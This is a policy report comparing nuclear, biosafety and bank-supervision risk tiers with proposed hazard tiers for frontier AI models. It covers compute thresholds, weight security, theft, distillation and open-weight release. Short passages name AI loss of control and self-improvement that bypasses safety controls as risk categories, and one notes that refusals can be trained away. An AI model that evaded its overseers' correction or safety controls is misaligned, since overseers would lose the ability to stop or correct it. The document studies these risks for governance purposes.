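# Why risk tiers built on materials and institutions transfer poorly to frontier AI

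## What a risk tier is, and the precedents proposed for AI

A risk tier is a class that a regulator uses to decide how strictly to treat something dangerous. The regulator measures some property of the thing, uses the result to assign it to a tier, and applies that tier's fixed set of duties, which are stricter in higher tiers. Governments have regulated nuclear material, disease-causing microbes and large banks this way for years. Since 2023, lawmakers and AI companies have proposed similar tiers for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, and some have openly used the older schemes as templates.

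On November 17, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, announced *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy plan rather than a bill (Targeted News Service). Kelly objects that AI companies decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, while nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories that each have required safeguards. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to jointly write a common scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards to match each level. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning an AI system that the people responsible for it can no longer correct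 or stop. Kelly would base the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

He also wants federal examiners to work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models during development. They would test whether each model's safeguards fit its risk and protect it from theft and misuse. He borrows this approach from the oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The rest of the plan, which has little to do with tiers, would put military AI under rules like those for new weapons.

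### The four parts of a tier

A risk tier has four parts: the thing classified, the proxy (something easy to measure that a regulator uses in place of the danger), the cutoffs (the proxy values that separate the tiers), and the duties attached to each tier.

The ATOMIC Act, a bill from August 2026, has all four. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, sponsored the bill, under which Energy Department laboratories would test AI systems for nuclear-related dangers before public release. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), it applies to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or have used a very large amount of computing to train their models. The proxies are therefore dollars and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The compute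 cutoff is 10^26 operations. (KSL gives the figure as operations per second, but that is a speed, and the drafters almost certainly mean a total.) The duty is to undergo testing, and it is a light one, since Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the reporter that the bill was "not putting guardrails on it."

That bill uses training compute to classify models and investment to classify companies. A rule that classifies companies covers every harmless model a rich company makes, and a rule that classifies models by compute can miss a dangerous one that took little compute to train.

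Kelly's plan meets only part of this checklist. It specifies what to classify (models) and who would write the duties, but it contains no proxy or cutoffs. The agencies would have to find those in their six months, and the whole comparison with nuclear material and germs depends on whether they could.

Lawmakers have chosen different proxies for risk. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law uses the same compute cutoff of 10^26. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed basing review on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her principles call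 for heightened review of systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" or can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls.

The companies mostly follow Cantwell's approach in their own voluntary policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of these policies, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Nvidia's, and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as giving novices significant help in making a biological weapon, that triggers new duties once a model has it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets separate risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, so a single model can be in a high tier for one risk and a low tier for another. Google DeepMind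 (2025) ties its strictest measures to "critical capability levels" and applies some measures before a model reaches them. In April 2026 the company added another kind of level, "tracked capability levels."

China is also developing a scheme for grading AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, includes an appendix of grading principles. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what it measures.

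### The three precedents

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories based on how bad an accidental release would be. For most buildings, it uses the quantity of each radioactive isotope inside as a proxy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also works from quantities, but its purpose is to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It relies on material accountancy, which means checking by measurement that the nuclear material present matches the records. Kelly cites the Energy Department's categories, though much of what he wants the AI levels to prevent is theft and misuse.

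For microbes, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health match laboratory work to one of four biosafety levels. BSL-1 suits organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, and BSL-4 is for agents like Ebola virus. Each level applies to work with a particular organism, and the proxy for risk is mostly the organism's identity, because doctors already know how it spreads and how often it kills. Procedures that release more of the organism into the air can raise the level. The federal government also keeps a list of select agents, pathogens and toxins whose possession requires registration. The cutoff for a pathogen is essentially whether it is on the list, and holdings of a listed toxin are exempt below a set amount.

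International regulators sort banks into tiers as whole institutions. They give each very large bank a score based on its size and related indicators, such as how much it lends to and borrows from other financial firms. A bank that scores high enough becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital, which rises in steps with the score.

Kelly invokes banks only for the examiners, but the G-SIB score is still relevant because somebody has to decide which companies get examiners. American supervisors station staff at the largest banks and not at every small-town lender, which creates a tier with size as the main proxy. ARI (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also relies on a tier. The government would examine each "covered developer" from the outset, so the definition of "covered" would determine which companies are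 examined. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, likened AI companies to carmakers, banks and drug firms, industries that already have clear federal rules.

Nuclear power plants are a simpler case for examiners because it is clear what counts as one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

For AI, a regulator would be measuring a frontier model, which is a very large neural network. The network is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone with that file, suitable chips and ordinary software can run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

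The weights begin as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (short chunks of text, often parts of words), and at each point the network predicts the next one. Software compares the prediction with the real token, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. This repeats for months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Predicting text about chemistry or computer code well turns out to require something that functions like knowledge of chemistry or code, so the finished weights contain many abilities that nobody added individually.

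Training compute is the size of this effort, and a common rule of thumb gives it in advance. Producing a guess takes about two operations per weight per token, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations, which is right at the ATOMIC Act's cutoff. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for those only the active weights count. A developer can do this calculation before renting any chips, which is a large part of why lawmakers like the measure. But the formula has no term for what the model will be able to do.

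The developer then post-trains the model on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions software can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Post-training can change a model's abilities substantially with a small share of the total compute. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further at any time, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

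Some of the training material may come from another model, a practice called distillation. A distilled model can have much of its source's ability with far less training compute. When the KSL reporter asked whether smaller companies might pose the nuclear risk, Caprio brought up the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said had put "millions and millions of questions" to American models and recorded the answers.

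Running the model takes little compute compared with training it. Each token of output takes about two operations per weight, so the trillion-weight model above uses around 2 × 10^12 operations per token, and the compute used to train it could generate some fifty trillion tokens. Users can get more from the model by letting it reason at length before it answers, running thousands of copies at once, or connecting it to a web browser and a programming environment. These methods can greatly improve performance on hard tasks, and the training compute includes none of the resources they use.

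This is also why it takes work to find out what a model can do. Testers use prompting, tools and further training to draw out the most it is capable of, which is called elicitation. A weak attempt gives a falsely reassuring result.

### The argument in premises

The case against carrying the older tiers over to AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Tiers classify well when five conditions hold: an inspector can locate the thing that the tier counts; people know how dangerous it is before they handle it; the ratio of count to danger changes slowly; the danger is of one kind; and the size of the holder tracks the harm the holder could do.
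2. The tiers for nuclear material, pathogens and banks largely meet these conditions.
3. No available proxy for AI meets them.
4. So tiers copied from these precedents will misclassify AI models.

A dangerous model can be misclassified into a low tier, where its developer owes few duties, or a harmless one into a high tier, which costs its developer money needlessly. Each of the conditions prevents one way of making these errors. If inspectors cannot find the thing they count, their total is wrong, and so is any tier that depends on it. If nobody knows the danger until after handling, the precautions come too late. If the danger is of several kinds, a single number has to rank a model that is good at hacking and useless at virology against a model with the opposite profile. And if small holders can do as much harm as large ones, examiners stationed at the large ones will miss the danger at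 the small ones.

To see why the ratio must stay stable, suppose danger is roughly proportional to the count, with ratio *r*, and the regulator will tolerate danger up to *D* before stricter duties begin. The right cutoff is then *D*/*r*. If *r* triples and the cutoff doesn't change, something just under the cutoff carries danger of about 3*D* but still faces only the lighter duties. For plutonium, *r* barely changes from decade to decade. For AI, *r* rises whenever algorithmic efficiency improves, that is, whenever new methods reach the same performance with less compute. How fast this happens is an empirical question, but even ARI, which supports federal standards, expects it to cause trouble. ARI wants companies to file confidential quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research because it considers this capability the most likely to let development outpace any fixed schedule for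 reviewing the standards.

The argument has a logical gap. Premise 1 gives conditions under which tiers work, but it does not follow that tiers fail without them. The argument also needs the stronger claim that tiers lacking these conditions go wrong often enough to matter, and that no other feature of the scheme compensates. That claim is plausible for some of the conditions and doubtful for others. For instance, a regulator who can revise a cutoff every few months can tolerate a ratio that changes.

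The word "largely" in premise 2 also obscures important exceptions, since none of the three precedents relies on all five conditions. A laboratory's size has little bearing on its biosafety level, and bank regulators don't have to check whether a bank has been copied to another country. If a precedent has worked for decades without meeting one of the conditions, an AI tier's failure to meet that condition is weaker evidence against the tier.

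Premise 3 is the boldest, since a single good proxy would refute it. The obvious candidate is a direct test of capabilities, which Cantwell and most of the companies favor. Someone who accepts everything above about training compute and company size could still think that such tests make risk tiers workable for AI, and would then want Kelly's agencies to spend their six months on the tests.

Someone could accept that risk tiers transfer poorly to AI and still support them. Kelly starts from the premise that companies now write their own rules with almost no oversight, and a scale that puts some models in the wrong tier could still be better than that. Whether it is depends on how many models are misplaced, whether they are placed too high or too low, and whether the dangerous ones are among them. This report therefore examines the conditions one at a time, first for the precedent that depends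 on each most and then for AI.

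## Counting fissile material and controlling weights that can be copied

Nuclear safeguards depend more than the other precedents on inspectors being able to find what they count. Plutonium has a mass and sits in a particular building, and when some of it leaves, the building holds less. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place, and much of the case against basing AI regulation on nuclear safeguards follows from that difference.

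### Significant quantities and protection categories

IAEA inspectors work in units called significant quantities, each the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make an explosive device. The IAEA (2022) sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of which is the isotope uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which fuels most nuclear power plants. Nearly two tonnes of typical reactor fuel contain that 75 kg, and a state would have to enrich the fuel much further before it could use it in a weapon.

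The cutoffs depend partly on budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the U.S. Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA switched to 4 kg, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states treat the figure as a political question. The uranium figures have stayed the same since the agency's first glossary in 1980.

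The IAEA also sets deadlines for noticing a loss. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives them as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency bases them loosely on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Cochran thought the one-month goal was inadequate, since a well-prepared state might need less than a month and diplomats would need more than a month to stop it. Inspections were also less frequent than the goals called for.

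A separate scheme determines how heavily an operator must guard the material. The table gives the limits in *Appendix M to Part 110*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that takes them from IAEA guidance. The uranium rows count only the uranium-235.

| Material not yet used in a reactor | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
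| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

These categories are risk tiers in the full sense. They use mass, adjusted for the type of material, as a proxy for risk, and impose stricter duties as the mass rises. Operators may keep Category III material in an area with controlled access, but they must keep Category II material inside a guarded perimeter and Category I material in a further protected area within that perimeter. Regulators may also move some fuel down a category while it is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it.

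Category I starts at 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity, because the two thresholds address different threats. The categories determine what guards and fences are needed to stop thieves, while IAEA inspectors use significant quantities to check whether a government has diverted material from its own plants.

### The balance equation

Material accountancy is a stocktaking. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each area, and periodically measures everything inside. IAEA inspectors then check the operator's books, partly by taking measurements of their own. For each area and each period,

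material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 340 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. At a power reactor, where the fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Accounting is harder at a reprocessing plant, because the plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Liquid sits in pipes, powder sticks to equipment, and every measurement is slightly off, so the IAEA expects the amount to differ from zero.

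The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when a reprocessing plant closes its plutonium balance. Johnson (2009), who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Japan's Rokkasho plant, applied that figure to the plant in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*. Rokkasho was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

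An inspector can reliably detect only losses much larger than 80 kg. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the measurement error, keeping false alarms to 5% of years means raising the alarm only when more than 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg, is unaccounted for. Someone would then have to take about 263 kg for the alarm to be 95% likely to go off. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, get 246 kg for a plant of this size, which is more than thirty significant quantities. If someone took one significant quantity, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% when nobody has taken anything.

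In theory, more frequent balances would help a great deal. The plant would handle about 160 kg in a week, and 1% of that is only 1.6 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues note that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators must estimate what is in the pipes with instruments that have their own errors. Johnson proposed adding other measures, including random inspections at short notice. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

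Fissile material accounting has a poor record. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994, and the operator eventually spent $100 million clearing out and replacing equipment, which reduced the figure to below 10 kg. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe for months before anybody noticed in 2005. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards at such plants can't come close to giving timely warning when a bomb's worth of plutonium goes missing.

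But their evidence also shows the strengths of accountancy. The plant's accounting staff saw the first sign of the THORP leak when less material arrived than they expected from the books, while several of the safety detectors were broken. In both cases the plutonium still existed somewhere, and people who searched long enough could find and weigh it. An operator can miss a loss for months, but the loss stays in the books until somebody explains it.

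The balance also covers only material that a state has declared, so counting alone is not enough even for nuclear material. After inspectors found undeclared material and sites in some countries, the IAEA began a program in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That program led to a 1997 agreement on wider access for inspectors.

### Why the books always balance for weights

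Suppose an inspector applies the same equation to the weights of a frontier model. The developer starts the year with one master copy, receives none, ships none and ends with one, so the amount unaccounted for is zero. It would still be zero if an employee had copied the file in March and sold it, because copying leaves the original in place. Better instruments wouldn't help, since the inspector has measured everything correctly.

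Counting copies instead of files poses a different problem. A developer that serves a model to millions of people loads its weights onto many machines, and the number changes with demand throughout the day. An inspector could in principle log every copy the developer makes, but the log would include only copies made through the developer's own software, which a thief would avoid.

Copying is also fast. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy, and the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model takes about 27 minutes. The IAEA's one-month goal for detecting diverted plutonium makes some sense because a state needs time to turn the metal into a weapon. Someone who copies weights could have the model running the same day if the chips are ready, which leaves very little time to detect the copying and prevent the model's use.

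Developers can slow this down by limiting a server's outgoing traffic. At one megabit a second, the one-terabyte file takes about 93 days to leave, which gives somebody a decent chance of noticing. The limit does roughly what a radiation detector at the gate does for plutonium. But it only protects the exits that the company knows about, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

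The mass cutoffs don't carry over to model weights either. A thief who takes 400 g of plutonium has much less than one who takes 4 kg, and the protection categories reflect that. Half of a weights file is close to useless, and a second copy adds only a backup. Because quantity is a poor measure of how serious a theft of weights is, the tiers have to depend on what the model can do.

The IAEA can also stop safeguarding material once a reactor has consumed it or an operator has diluted it until it is unusable. A developer can delete a model's weights, but an inspector cannot confirm that no other copies exist.

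### How well developers guard the file

If nobody can count weights, the alternative is to guard them. The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could stop. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 stops professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 could plausibly stop their top-priority operations. The report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights, which helps explain why the higher levels are hard to reach.

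According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies are at roughly Level 3, the middle of the scale, although their models' hacking abilities may now rival those of some very sophisticated attackers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between Levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on parts of Level 4. Both figures are informed guesses because, as the speaker stressed, the companies don't disclose their levels.

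Nobody has reached Security Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices fall short of it, and that reaching it without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination among AI companies, data center operators and governments. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for data centers at that level. Because nobody has reached Level 5, a state that badly wants the weights of an American frontier model can probably get them. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen them, but a thief can copy weights without removing the originals, so the victim may not know. Meta did find out in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its LLaMA model online for anyone to download, about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers.

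The nuclear protection categories specify which protections each material needs. RAND's levels look similar but describe only the protections, so a regulator still needs some way to decide which models require each level.

Protecting the weights isn't enough if the training methods leak, because a rival can use them to train its own model. In a later study, RAND counted 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the know-how for training better models with less compute. It found these insights harder to protect than weights because the knowledge is spread across many people and systems, though it considered the problem manageable.

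### Taking the ability without the file

Distillation gets around both kinds of security because the person doing it uses the model as an ordinary customer would. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly produce. If each answer was a thousand tokens long, the answers totaled 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text. That is about a thousandth of the text used to train the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and much smaller than the weights.

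In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies and described distillation as the core of all six companies' strategy. They reported that the companies used resellers to hide who was asking, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some campaigns extracted the models' answers and their step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The agencies also said Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. At the end of the month, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

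Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in early 2025, on material gathered between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled all the listed models for later releases, but the advisory is better evidence that large-scale distillation happened than of what each model gained from it.

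China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. Anthropic agrees about the technique, and points out that companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Its complaint is about fraud and breach of terms. The legal dispute hardly matters for a risk tier, because both sides describe a method that can move dangerous abilities from a model in a high tier to one that nobody has classified.

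Distillation is more limited than theft because a student model learns only from the answers its teacher gives. If Claude refuses to help with a pathogen, the student can't learn a recipe from the refusals. It can still learn general programming and scientific reasoning from harmless answers, though, and strong programming skill is a large part of what makes a model dangerous for hacking. The agencies' advice to American companies includes subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. That could protect the model's value, but it would also penalize honest customers suspected by mistake.

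### Weights that developers give away

Developers of open-weight models skip all of this by publishing the weights. Nobody can recall them afterward, because everyone who downloaded them has a full working copy. Those people can also train away the model's refusals, which *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes as easy and inexpensive. A company that runs its own model can screen requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can do neither for copies that other people run on their own machines.

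The danger depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind were free to download. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on general benchmarks. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, and researchers credit China's embrace of them with narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The lag can be shorter than average in the abilities that matter most. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, rivaled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry also reported.

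The lag before open-weight models catch up limits how much a strict tier can achieve. Suppose a law requires an American company to guard a model at Level 5 because it can help novices make a weapon, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears three months later. The expensive security has then delayed public access to that ability by three months. The delay could still be valuable if people use it well, for example by finding and fixing software flaws with the model before every hacker has a similar one. But guarding a model's weights can't keep its abilities out of reach once others publish a comparable model, whereas plutonium in a vault stays out of reach for as long as the guards do their job.

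### The case against the nuclear model, and some replies

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials that give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. AI is software, which Afina and Lewis consider difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source models spread. They suggest looking at drug regulators instead.

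*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the economic version of this argument. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which has to control something outsiders can't get elsewhere, as it does with plutonium and enriched uranium. AI's closest equivalent is the advanced chip, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of those into China. Rival chipmakers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Good open-weight models weaken the cartel further, since a country that can download them has less reason to hoard chips.

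I see no way around these arguments against material accountancy for weights. They are weaker against tiers in general, partly because nuclear control never relied on accountancy alone. Afina and Lewis themselves call the IAEA's safeguarding "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. The IAEA achieved this even though its accounting could not reliably detect a missing significant quantity at the largest plants. Seals, cameras, surprise visits and armed guards evidently contributed much to that success, and none of them requires a balance equation. Guards and surprise visits could protect a data center too.

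Pathogens are a better test of the claim that copying defeats tiers, because they copy themselves. A laboratory worker can grow a trace of bacteria into a flaskful in a day or so, and a thief who takes a drop leaves the original culture in the freezer. Biosafety tiers have not failed as a result, so copying does not always defeat tiers. The American select agent rules account for copying by controlling who may hold a listed pathogen and where, in any amount. They set quantity limits only for the listed toxins, which can't reproduce.

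Applied to AI, this would mean licensing the organizations that hold the weights of a dangerous model, vetting the staff who can access them, and setting security standards for the buildings. Regulators would not need to count copies, but they would need to know who holds the weights, which becomes impossible as soon as the weights are openly released. The pathogen rules faced a somewhat similar problem when scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. But making a live virus from that sequence still took a specialized laboratory and skilled people, whereas running a model from published weights takes chips and free software.

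Copied weights still need chips to run, which limits some threats. To load one copy of a two-terabyte model onto chips that hold 192 gigabytes each, a thief needs at least eleven of them. Compressing each weight from two bytes to half a byte cuts that to three, with some loss of quality. A small group could rent either setup. One copy is enough for someone who wants advice on making a weapon, so the need for chips provides almost no protection in that case. A government that wants to run a hundred thousand copies as hackers or researchers needs a very large number of chips, which are expensive, heavy and hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero, who think the nuclear analogy is mostly misleading, accept that governments can control compute and estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's total.

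## Named pathogens and AI capabilities found only after training

Pathogen rules can work even though pathogens can be copied, partly because the rules depend on what an organism does and hardly at all on how much of it a laboratory holds. This requires knowing what the organism does before handling it, which people usually do because it has already made people ill and doctors have studied the cases. AI developers, however, build a frontier model first and find out afterward what it can do.

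### From risk group to biosafety level

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American biomedical research, and institutions that take its money for genetic engineering must follow its guidelines. The current version, NIH (2024), sorts organisms into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment |
|---|---|---|
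| 1 | None known | Not needed |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | Sometimes available |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Usually unavailable |

Everything in the table comes from experience with past infections. The last column also depends on medicine, so an organism can move to a lower group when somebody develops a vaccine.

The lead researcher starts with the organism's risk group, then considers the planned work and factors such as how much of the organism the laboratory will grow, how it spreads, and how small a dose can infect someone. The resulting biosafety level can match the risk group or be higher or lower. For example, laboratories handle blood samples from people with HIV at BSL-2. A laboratory that produces research quantities of the virus can stay in a BSL-2 room but must add BSL-3 precautions, and one that works with industrial volumes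 needs a BSL-3 facility.

For riskier experiments, a biosafety committee at the institution must approve the assessment before work begins, and a few kinds of experiment also need the NIH director's approval. Approval therefore comes after the assessment, which relies on what people already know about the organism.

The scheme leaves more to judgment than its four numbered levels suggest. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process." CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the manual that describes the levels, describes itself as advisory and says no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. If the agencies in Senator Kelly's plan copied the levels without the local committees, they would leave out the people who decide which level applies.

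### The select agent list

Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, whereas the government keeps the select agent list to stop people from obtaining organisms they could use as weapons. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must secure it, keep an inventory, and have the FBI check the background of everyone with access. Violators face up to ten years in prison.

The law requires officials to consider an agent's effect on human health and how contagious it is, according to the Federal Register (2024). A working group reviews the select agent list every two years. According to APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, the group also considers available treatments, damage to farming, and whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease it causes. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* records that the government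 removed five agents in December 2024, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria. The recommended biosafety levels for *Brucella* did not change, since the bacteria can still infect a careless worker.

In the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a committee of scientists found that officials also weigh public perception and intelligence data when deciding what to list, so "select agent" is more a policy label than a scientific one. The select agent list leaves out any new organism until scientists have named and studied it. The committee considered this appropriate because the list is meant to keep known dangers out of the wrong hands.

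The delay is tolerable for pathogens because dangerous new ones rarely appear. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so a list that officials revised every two years would mostly cover models their developers had already replaced.

### A virus with no record

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how the system handles an organism that nobody has studied. On February 2, 2020, CDC acknowledged in its *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) that it did not fully understand how the virus spread or caused disease, and asked laboratories to take precautions until it knew more. In March, the World Health Organization based its advice on the procedure, recommending BSL-2 procedures for diagnostic tests that do not grow the virus in its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020). Laboratories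 that grew the virus worked at BSL-3.

NIH told biosafety committees to start from risk group 3 for SARS-CoV-2. The notice, reproduced in East Tennessee State University's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidance*, warned that the group might change once treatments or a vaccine became available. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* explains that the NIH list puts the viruses behind SARS and MERS in group 3 and all other coronaviruses in group 2. Officials could compare the new virus with these known relatives, and because it was closely related to the SARS virus, they had good reason to choose the higher group.

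On December 20, 2024, NIH moved the virus down to group 2 and the CDC withdrew its interim BSL-3 advice, according to the University of Michigan's *Research Involving SARS CoV 2*. The provisional group had lasted almost five years and was one step higher than the final one. This was a mistake in the safe direction, but it meant that laboratories without BSL-3 rooms could not grow the virus during a pandemic.

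Classifying by comparison worked well here, but officials had a great deal of evidence to help them. By the time the CDC published its first guidance, thousands of people had caught the virus, and hospitals were reporting who became ill and how badly. The corresponding evidence for an AI model would be a record of what people have done with it, which builds up only after release.

### Predicting danger from a genome

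In 2006, a federal advisory board asked whether regulators could replace the list of named agents with a system that predicts danger from a DNA sequence. Such a system would have let officials classify a new organism before it infected anyone.

The National Research Council committee formed to study that proposal concluded that prediction was not feasible. Even the simplest case, predicting what a single protein does, was difficult in 2010. Predicting whether an organism will cause disease and spread is much harder, because that depends on how thousands of genes interact with the host and the environment. The committee wrote that, for the foreseeable future, the only reliable guide to an agent's hazard would be "actual experience" with it. It thought a predictive system might be decades away, and possibly more than a century.

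The National Research Council did think regulators could use a more modest method, which it called classification. Software can compare a new sequence with known ones and decide whether it is close enough to a listed agent to count as that agent. The council suggested testing how many of the agent's parts are present and how similar each part is. These tests don't show whether the organism would work, but a company that makes DNA to order could use them to decide whether an order needs a license.

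An AI model's weights are similar to a genome. They describe the model completely, but nobody can currently work out from them alone everything the model can do. A regulator could detect a lightly modified copy of a dangerous model by comparing its weights with those of known models. This comparison would not identify a newly trained model with the same abilities, because its weights would look unrelated.

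The committee also argued that someone who cannot predict what a genome will do cannot design a new pathogen from scratch, so the inability to predict danger also limits people's ability to create it. Biology has moved on since 2010, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes growing concern about AI tools that can help design proteins and organisms. The committee's reassurance does not carry over to AI. Developers have never needed to predict a model's abilities in order to create them, since training produces abilities that nobody designed.

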